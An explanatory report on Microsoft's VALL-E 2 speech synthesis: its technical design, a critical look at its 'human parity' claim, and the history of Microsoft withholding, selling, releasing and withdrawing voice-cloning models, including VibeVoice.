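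Suppose that, during a pause, the code for silence has a probability of 0.9 and *v* is 0.8. The nucleus then contains only silence, so nucleus sampling chooses it every time. Under the new rule, silence soon exceeds its allowed share of the last ten codes, and the system starts drawing from the full range of codes, with a one-in-ten chance of producing something else each time. If the probabilities stay the same, the chance of remaining silent for another 20 steps, about a quarter of a second, is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. Once a different code appears, the model has a new context to continue from.

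This lets the system run with *v* as low as zero, taking the most likely code unless the output begins to repeat. The extra draw adds almost no time.

The other change, grouped code modeling, shortens the sequence. VALL-E 2 can write *G* codes of the first column per step, so for ten seconds of speech, groups of two cut VALL-E's 750 steps to 375 and groups of four to about 188. For *T* codes in the first column and text *y*, the probability becomes:

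$$p(c_{:,1}\mid y) = \prod_{g=0}^{T/G-1}\;\prod_{t=gG+1}^{(g+1)G} p(c_{t,1}\mid c_{\le gG,1},\, y)$$

Each code depends on all the earlier groups but not on the other codes in its own group. This probably explains why large groups do badly. With a full sentence as the prompt, LibriSpeech WER was 1.5% for single codes and for pairs, 2.2% for groups of four and 4.2% for groups of eight. On VCTK, pairs reduced WER from 3.3% to 2.3% when the prompt was ten seconds long, which Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute to the shorter sequence.

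The VALL-E 2 paper also criticizes the rival family of systems, which fix durations in advance. It argues that this rules out many possible readings of a sentence before any sound is generated, which harms prosody and naturalness. It adds that these systems depend on an alignment tool, which introduces errors into the training data and makes it harder to add more. VALL-E 2 was trained on 50,000 hours of recordings paired only with their transcripts. The additional data mattered less than this argument implies, since 10,000 hours gave similar results to 50,000 on LibriSpeech.

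The argument about prosody remains open. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested VALL-E 2 directly against a retrained VALL-E. For other systems, including NaturalSpeech 3, they used each paper's published results relative to that paper's own recordings, so the comparison mixes different listeners and test clips.

### What "human parity" meant

Twenty native speakers of American English rated VALL-E 2 on one sentence from each of 40 LibriSpeech speakers and 60 VCTK speakers. The table shows their ratings and the automatic scores for a single attempt at each sentence. The LibriSpeech prompts were whole sentences, and the VCTK prompts here lasted about three seconds.

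| Test set | Measure | Recordings | VALL-E, retrained | VALL-E 2 | VALL-E 2, groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | WER | 1.6% | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| LibriSpeech | SMOS | 4.13 | 4.45 | 4.61 | 4.51 |
| LibriSpeech | CMOS | 0 | -0.268 | +0.033 | -0.167 |
| LibriSpeech | Automatic similarity | 0.779 | 0.633 | 0.643 | 0.635 |
| VCTK | WER | 0.3% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| VCTK | SMOS | 4.47 | 4.32 | 4.42 | 4.47 |
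| VCTK | CMOS | 0 | +0.028 | +0.207 | +0.163 |
| VCTK | Automatic similarity | 0.623 | 0.430 | 0.447 | 0.426 |

Chen, Liu and colleagues claimed that VALL-E 2 was the first zero-shot TTS system to reach "human parity", which they defined as scoring better than the reference recordings on WER, SMOS and CMOS. On LibriSpeech, the version without grouping meets this definition, but by only 0.1 percentage points in WER and 0.033 in CMOS.

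On VCTK, both versions in the table have a higher WER than the recordings, and the version with pairs ties with them on SMOS. The researchers also generated each sentence five times and kept the best attempt, judged partly by WER itself. This brought the ungrouped version's WER down to 0.0%, but its SMOS of 4.42 was still below the recordings' 4.47. The gap in SMOS grew with ten-second prompts, where the ungrouped version scored 3.95 and the version with pairs 4.26, against 4.74 for the recordings. Perhaps a longer sample of the real voice gave listeners more to compare the copy with.

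VALL-E 2's claim to be first is also doubtful. Three months earlier, Ju and colleagues had claimed that NaturalSpeech 3 was the first to reach "human-level" quality on LibriSpeech. They based this on how close the scores were, although listeners preferred the human recordings by 0.08 points.

Neither claim follows the statistical definition that Tan's group had set in 2022. VALL-E 2's LibriSpeech test, with 40 utterances and 20 judges, was smaller than that definition's guidelines require, and the paper reports no significance test for its CMOS results. The 2022 definition also requires that listeners detect no difference in quality, while the 2024 definition requires only that the synthetic speech score higher on average, by any amount. A clear preference for the synthetic voice would therefore meet the 2024 definition but fail the 2022 one. VALL-E 2's +0.207 on VCTK could be such a case,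 since a gap of 0.19 was significant in the NaturalSpeech test.

A synthetic voice can beat a real one on all three measures and still be distinguishable from the person it imitates. A second real recording of a speaker may differ from the prompt in mood, pace or distance from the microphone. A system that continues the prompt copies those features along with the voice, which can raise its SMOS. That would explain why even the original VALL-E had a higher SMOS than the real speakers on LibriSpeech (4.45 to 4.13) but a lower score from the speaker-verification network (0.633 to 0.779). Some of the gap in verification scores comes from the codec, which lowers the score of real recordings to 0.715 when it compresses and rebuilds them.

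A clean, even reading can score higher on CMOS than a noisy or hesitant recording. In 2023, listeners had already preferred NaturalSpeech 2 to the VCTK recordings by 0.21, though they rated its similarity to the speaker at 3.62, against 4.05 for the real voice. WER is lower when the pronunciation is easy for a speech recognizer to transcribe. On the same test, it was 9.49% for the real recordings and 6.72% for NaturalSpeech 2. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports that pushing error rates lower consistently made speech less natural and expressive.

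None of these tests had listeners pick out the synthetic speech, or had people who knew the speaker judge whether the voice was right. Chen, Liu and colleagues state that their conclusion rests solely on LibriSpeech and VCTK, which contain only read speech.

### Where zero-shot speech stood by 2026

Later systems have partly merged the two approaches. *CLEAR* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) generates speech one step at a time, like VALL-E, but each step produces a continuous vector, as in NaturalSpeech 2, using a small diffusion-like network. Its codec needs only about eight vectors per second, so ten seconds of speech take around 78 steps instead of VALL-E's 750. It reached a word error rate of 1.88% on LibriSpeech and can begin speaking after 96 milliseconds.

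Synthetic speech now often scores better than human recordings on automatic measures. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* compiles English results in which the recordings have a WER of 2.14% and Qwen3-TTS has 1.24%, while Seed-TTS beats the recordings on automatic speaker similarity, 0.762 to 0.734. But in *CtrlSpeech* (2026), listeners preferred the recordings by 0.16 to a system with 600 million parameters, and rated them slightly closer to the speaker, 3.90 to 3.81, even though the system's WER on a version of LibriSpeech was 2.46%, close to the recordings' 2.40%.

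## 2023 to 2026: What Microsoft withheld, sold, released and withdrew

Microsoft published papers and audio samples for VALL-E and VALL-E 2 but no trained models, so outside researchers could not repeat its tests. News reports said Microsoft withheld the models because the technology was too dangerous. Microsoft's own statements are less definite, though its 2024 statement went further than the 2023 paper.

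### What Microsoft said about misuse

Wang and colleagues discussed misuse in a few sentences at the end of the January 2023 paper. They wrote that someone could use VALL-E to fool a voice identification system or impersonate a particular speaker. They thought it was possible to build a model that detects VALL-E's output, and they promised to follow Microsoft's AI principles when developing the system further. They announced no decision about releasing VALL-E. The paper's first page links to one of Microsoft's public code repositories.

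The paper's automatic similarity scores are somewhat relevant to the first risk, since they come from a network built to verify speakers. But they are averages, so they do not show how often a clone would pass a security check, which depends on how strict the system is.

AI Business' *Microsoft's VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio* reported that Microsoft had released no code or repository, and suggested that potential misuse may be the reason. Tech Monitor also suggested that the risks could explain why Microsoft had been slow to publish the code or open the model to developers.

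Microsoft's demonstration page for VALL-E now has a longer ethics statement, which lists possible uses such as education, translation and accessibility, and repeats the two risks. In it, Microsoft calls for a way to ensure that each speaker approves, and a model that detects synthesized speech, before anyone uses the model on unseen speakers in the real world. The statement also includes instructions for reporting abuse. The site now covers VALL-E 2 too, so this wording may date from after January 2023.

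According to the statement, the researchers assumed in their experiments that the user agrees to be the target speaker. This was an assumption about how people would use such a system. The researchers took their test voices from existing collections of recordings and did not test a procedure for obtaining permission.

Microsoft did not explicitly refuse a release until 2024, when it called VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" on the system's page and wrote that it currently had "no plans to incorporate VALL-E 2 into a product" or to widen public access. The statement for VALL-E lacks that sentence but is otherwise almost identical.

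The press turned this into a stronger claim. Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* had "too dangerous to release" in its headline and attributed the judgement to scientists. OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, records a similar headline from TechSpot. According to the entry, Microsoft withheld the system to reduce misuse. The OECD classes the case as a hazard because nobody had reported harm.

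Misuse was probably part of the reason Microsoft withheld VALL-E 2, although Microsoft did not say so directly. Its refusal to release the model appears in the same paragraph as its warning about misuse, and a company cannot enforce speaker approval once people run the model on their own computers. But Microsoft never used the phrase "too dangerous", and a company may also keep a model back because it is unfinished or because it sells something similar. Meta and OpenAI explicitly cited misuse, Meta when it withheld its Voicebox model in June 2023 and OpenAI when it limited Voice Engine to a small group of partners in March 2024.

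### Selling voice cloning under consent rules

Microsoft was already selling voice cloning in 2024, when it published the VALL-E 2 statement and withheld that model. In November 2023 it had opened a preview of Personal Voice, a feature of its Azure cloud service. Approved customers could clone a voice if they supplied a recording of the speaker's consent, and Microsoft added a watermark to the audio. In a January 2024 post, Microsoft named VALL-E and NaturalSpeech 2 as research that was advancing models of this kind, but the post does not show that Personal Voice ran on either system.

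Microsoft AI, a separate division from Microsoft Research, has since supplied newer models for the service. In April 2026, *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*, by the division's head, Suleyman (2026), described MAI-Voice-1 as available on Microsoft's developer platform. MAI-Voice-2 followed in June, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026) announced MAI-Voice-2-Flash in July. By 1 October, the website menu on Microsoft AI's *Our first streaming transcription model debuts at no. 1 on Artificial Analysis* (2026) listed MAI-Voice-2.1 among the division's latest models.

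Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) gives the fullest account of the access rules. A customer applies to Microsoft for permission to use Personal Voice. Once approved, the customer uploads a recorded consent statement from the speaker and a voice sample of 5 to 60 seconds. The service creates a voice profile from these and can read new text in that voice. As with VALL-E, a new voice requires no retraining. Customers who do not need a particular person's voice can choose from a library of licensed ones.

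MAI-Voice-2 speaks 15 languages and costs $22 per million characters, enough for roughly 18 hours of speech at 150 words a minute. Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 1 Model Card* describes the same application process for the earlier model, so the process probably applies to MAI-Voice-2.1 too. Personal Voice is still on sale. In October 2026, Microsoft's *Turn enterprise knowledge into a personalized voice and avatar agent in minutes* promoted it as the voice for assistants that answer customers' questions.

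Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* claims that "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible." The procedure on the model card does not establish this. It relies on a consent recording that the customer supplies, and the card does not explain how Microsoft checks that the speaker made it. An impostor could try to fake the consent statement with a different cloning tool. Even so, the procedure makes abuse harder. Microsoft reviews each customer before granting access and, because the model stays on its servers, can cut a customer off later.

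Google's September 2026 models also require a consent check, after which they can copy a voice from 30 seconds of audio, according to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026). At least two of the largest technology companies therefore sell voice cloning, but both ask for evidence that the speaker agreed.

### VibeVoice: an open release and a partial withdrawal

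In August 2025, Microsoft Research took the opposite approach and released VibeVoice, a voice-cloning model that anyone could download. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the model. Its last author and contact person is Furu Wei, who was also the senior author of the VALL-E paper. VibeVoice turns a script into a conversation of up to 90 minutes between up to four speakers, imitating each voice from a sample. A language model processes the script and the samples, and a small diffusion network generates the speech as continuous vectors, at 7.5 per second compared with VALL-E's 75 time steps per second.

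The model was competitive with commercial products. Peng and colleagues had 24 people rate about an hour of generated conversation. The larger of two versions, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 3.76 out of 5, compared with 3.66 for a Google system and 3.40 for one from the voice company ElevenLabs. The lead over Google is small compared with the variation in individual ratings, which was about a point. The larger version was much better than the smaller one at copying voices in these conversations, with an automatic similarity score of 0.692 against 0.548.

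Peng and colleagues warned that people could use convincing fake audio for impersonation, fraud or disinformation, and recommended the model only for research and development. Microsoft's model card also described an audible disclaimer and a hidden watermark in the generated speech.

Microsoft published the code on 25 August and the larger model a day later, according to the project's log in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). An outside developer's backup of the project, *VibeVoice* (2025), records that Microsoft deleted the larger model and took the whole code repository offline on 4 September, then restored the repository the next day without its code. In place of the code was a statement that Microsoft had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

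Microsoft later changed this statement. In the original wording, which the backup preserves, Microsoft said the repository would stay disabled until it was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible". A copy of the project page from December 2025 still has this wording (Microsoft, 2025). By May 2026, Microsoft had changed the entry for 5 September to say only that it had removed the code, with no condition for restoring it.

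Neither version describes the misuse. A mirrored copy of Microsoft's documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, has only the words "Disabled due to widespread misuse" under the heading for installation and use, with no details of how many cases there were, what people made or whether anyone was harmed. The episode shows that Microsoft found enough misuse within eleven days to reverse an open release, but not that people used VibeVoice mainly to impersonate others, since "out-of-scope use" could cover many other things.

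The model remained available after the withdrawal. The outside developer had saved the code about two days before the deletion, and uploaded copies of the models to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. On 6 September, the developer announced that unofficial code for further training would follow.

Microsoft's next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B (December 2025), had tighter limits. It can start speaking in about 0.3 seconds, but it comes with a fixed set of voices. The original VibeVoice has an encoder that converts a recording into vectors the model can imitate. For the real-time model, Microsoft did this conversion itself and supplied only the results. In the model card, *VibeVoice*, Microsoft says it removed the acoustic tokenizer, the component that makes the conversion possible, to stop users from adding voices. On the project page, it says it supplies voices in this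 form to reduce both the risk of deepfakes and the delay before the first sound. Users who want another voice have to ask Microsoft's team.

The three models had different restrictions in mid-2026:

| Model | First released | Can users supply a new voice? | What Microsoft offered in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-1.5B | 25 August 2025 | Yes | Trained weights, without the original code |
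| VibeVoice-Large | 26 August 2025 | Yes | Nothing |
| VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B | 3 December 2025 | Only through Microsoft | Weights and code |

Microsoft never fully withdrew VibeVoice. In August 2026, its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page still offered the smaller model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the network behaves, as 5.41 gigabytes of files. The company had edited the page in January, four months after removing the code, so it probably had not left the weights up by mistake. In July, Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, its list of the available models, showed about 35,000 recent downloads of this version and 649,000 of the real-time one.

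The remaining model is the weaker one for long conversations, but it can still clone voices in short clips, which are enough to fake a brief voice message. On a standard set of short English utterances, Peng and colleagues reported a similarity score of 0.689 for it, compared with 0.762 for Seed-TTS, one of the strongest systems in their comparison. Deleting the larger model reduced what people could get from Microsoft, but they could still clone voices with the remaining one.

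### Whether listeners notice a clone

The danger of impersonation depends partly on whether people can hear that a voice is fake, which Microsoft's listening tests did not measure. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested this in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, using clones made with ElevenLabs' commercial service. When listeners compared a clip of a real speaker with a clone of that speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. When they heard single clips and judged whether each was real or generated, they correctly identified the clones only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

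These listeners knew some voices might be fake, which someone answering an unexpected call may not consider. But a relative or colleague of the speaker might notice an odd phrase or a wrong detail that a stranger would miss. The study did not test VALL-E or measure how often fraud succeeds. It suggests that people cannot rely on their ears to detect fake voices, which makes consent checks and automatic detection more important.

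### The arguments over withholding

Withholding the VALL-E model arguably achieved little, because Wang and colleagues' paper disclosed its design, the source of its training data and the name of its codec. Xu Tan's group at Microsoft then rebuilt VALL-E for its own comparisons, with word error rates close to the original's. Programmers outside the company also published reimplementations, and by August 2023 one project had released trained weights for its own version of VALL-E X, the bilingual successor.

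Other tools have since made voice cloning easy, so an impersonator does not need VALL-E. Devs explains in *Clone Your Voice* how to copy a voice from thirty seconds of audio with Chatterbox, a free, open-source model that runs on a laptop. The recording does not have to leave the user's computer, which protects the user's privacy but also means that no company can ask for the speaker's consent.

Defenders of withholding can reply that a method is much less useful than a trained model. To reproduce VALL-E, a group needs tens of thousands of hours of transcribed speech and the hardware and skill to train the network. Tan's group had these as part of a large company. Most people who would misuse a voice cloner lack them, but they can download a trained model. Free alternatives, which have become much better since 2023, weaken this reply. VALL-E's advantage over systems with public designs, such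 as YourTTS, was greatest when it appeared, so withholding it could have done the most good in the first months, before outsiders caught up.

A controlled service also lets Microsoft require a consent recording before it creates a Personal Voice profile, whereas anyone who has a model's code and weights can remove its consent check or watermarking step. VibeVoice-Realtime falls between the two, since Microsoft released the weights but withheld a component needed for cloning. That protects people only as long as nobody builds a replacement, and it also blocks legitimate uses, such as restoring the voice of a patient who has lost it.

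VibeVoice is the best evidence that a company cannot undo a release. Once an outsider had copied the files, Microsoft's withdrawal affected only its own pages. By withholding VALL-E, Microsoft kept the option of releasing it later, after seeing how people used similar tools. But VibeVoice does not show how much additional harm an open model causes, because the people who misused it might otherwise have used another free system. Nobody can begin to estimate that harm unless Microsoft publishes details of the misuse.

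Withholding the model also hindered research and safety work. Outsiders could not test the claim of human parity on new speakers or recordings, or generate large numbers of clips from the original model to train the kind of detector that Wang and colleagues had proposed. Microsoft could have reduced both problems by giving approved researchers access or by publishing a large set of labelled clips, without letting everyone clone voices.
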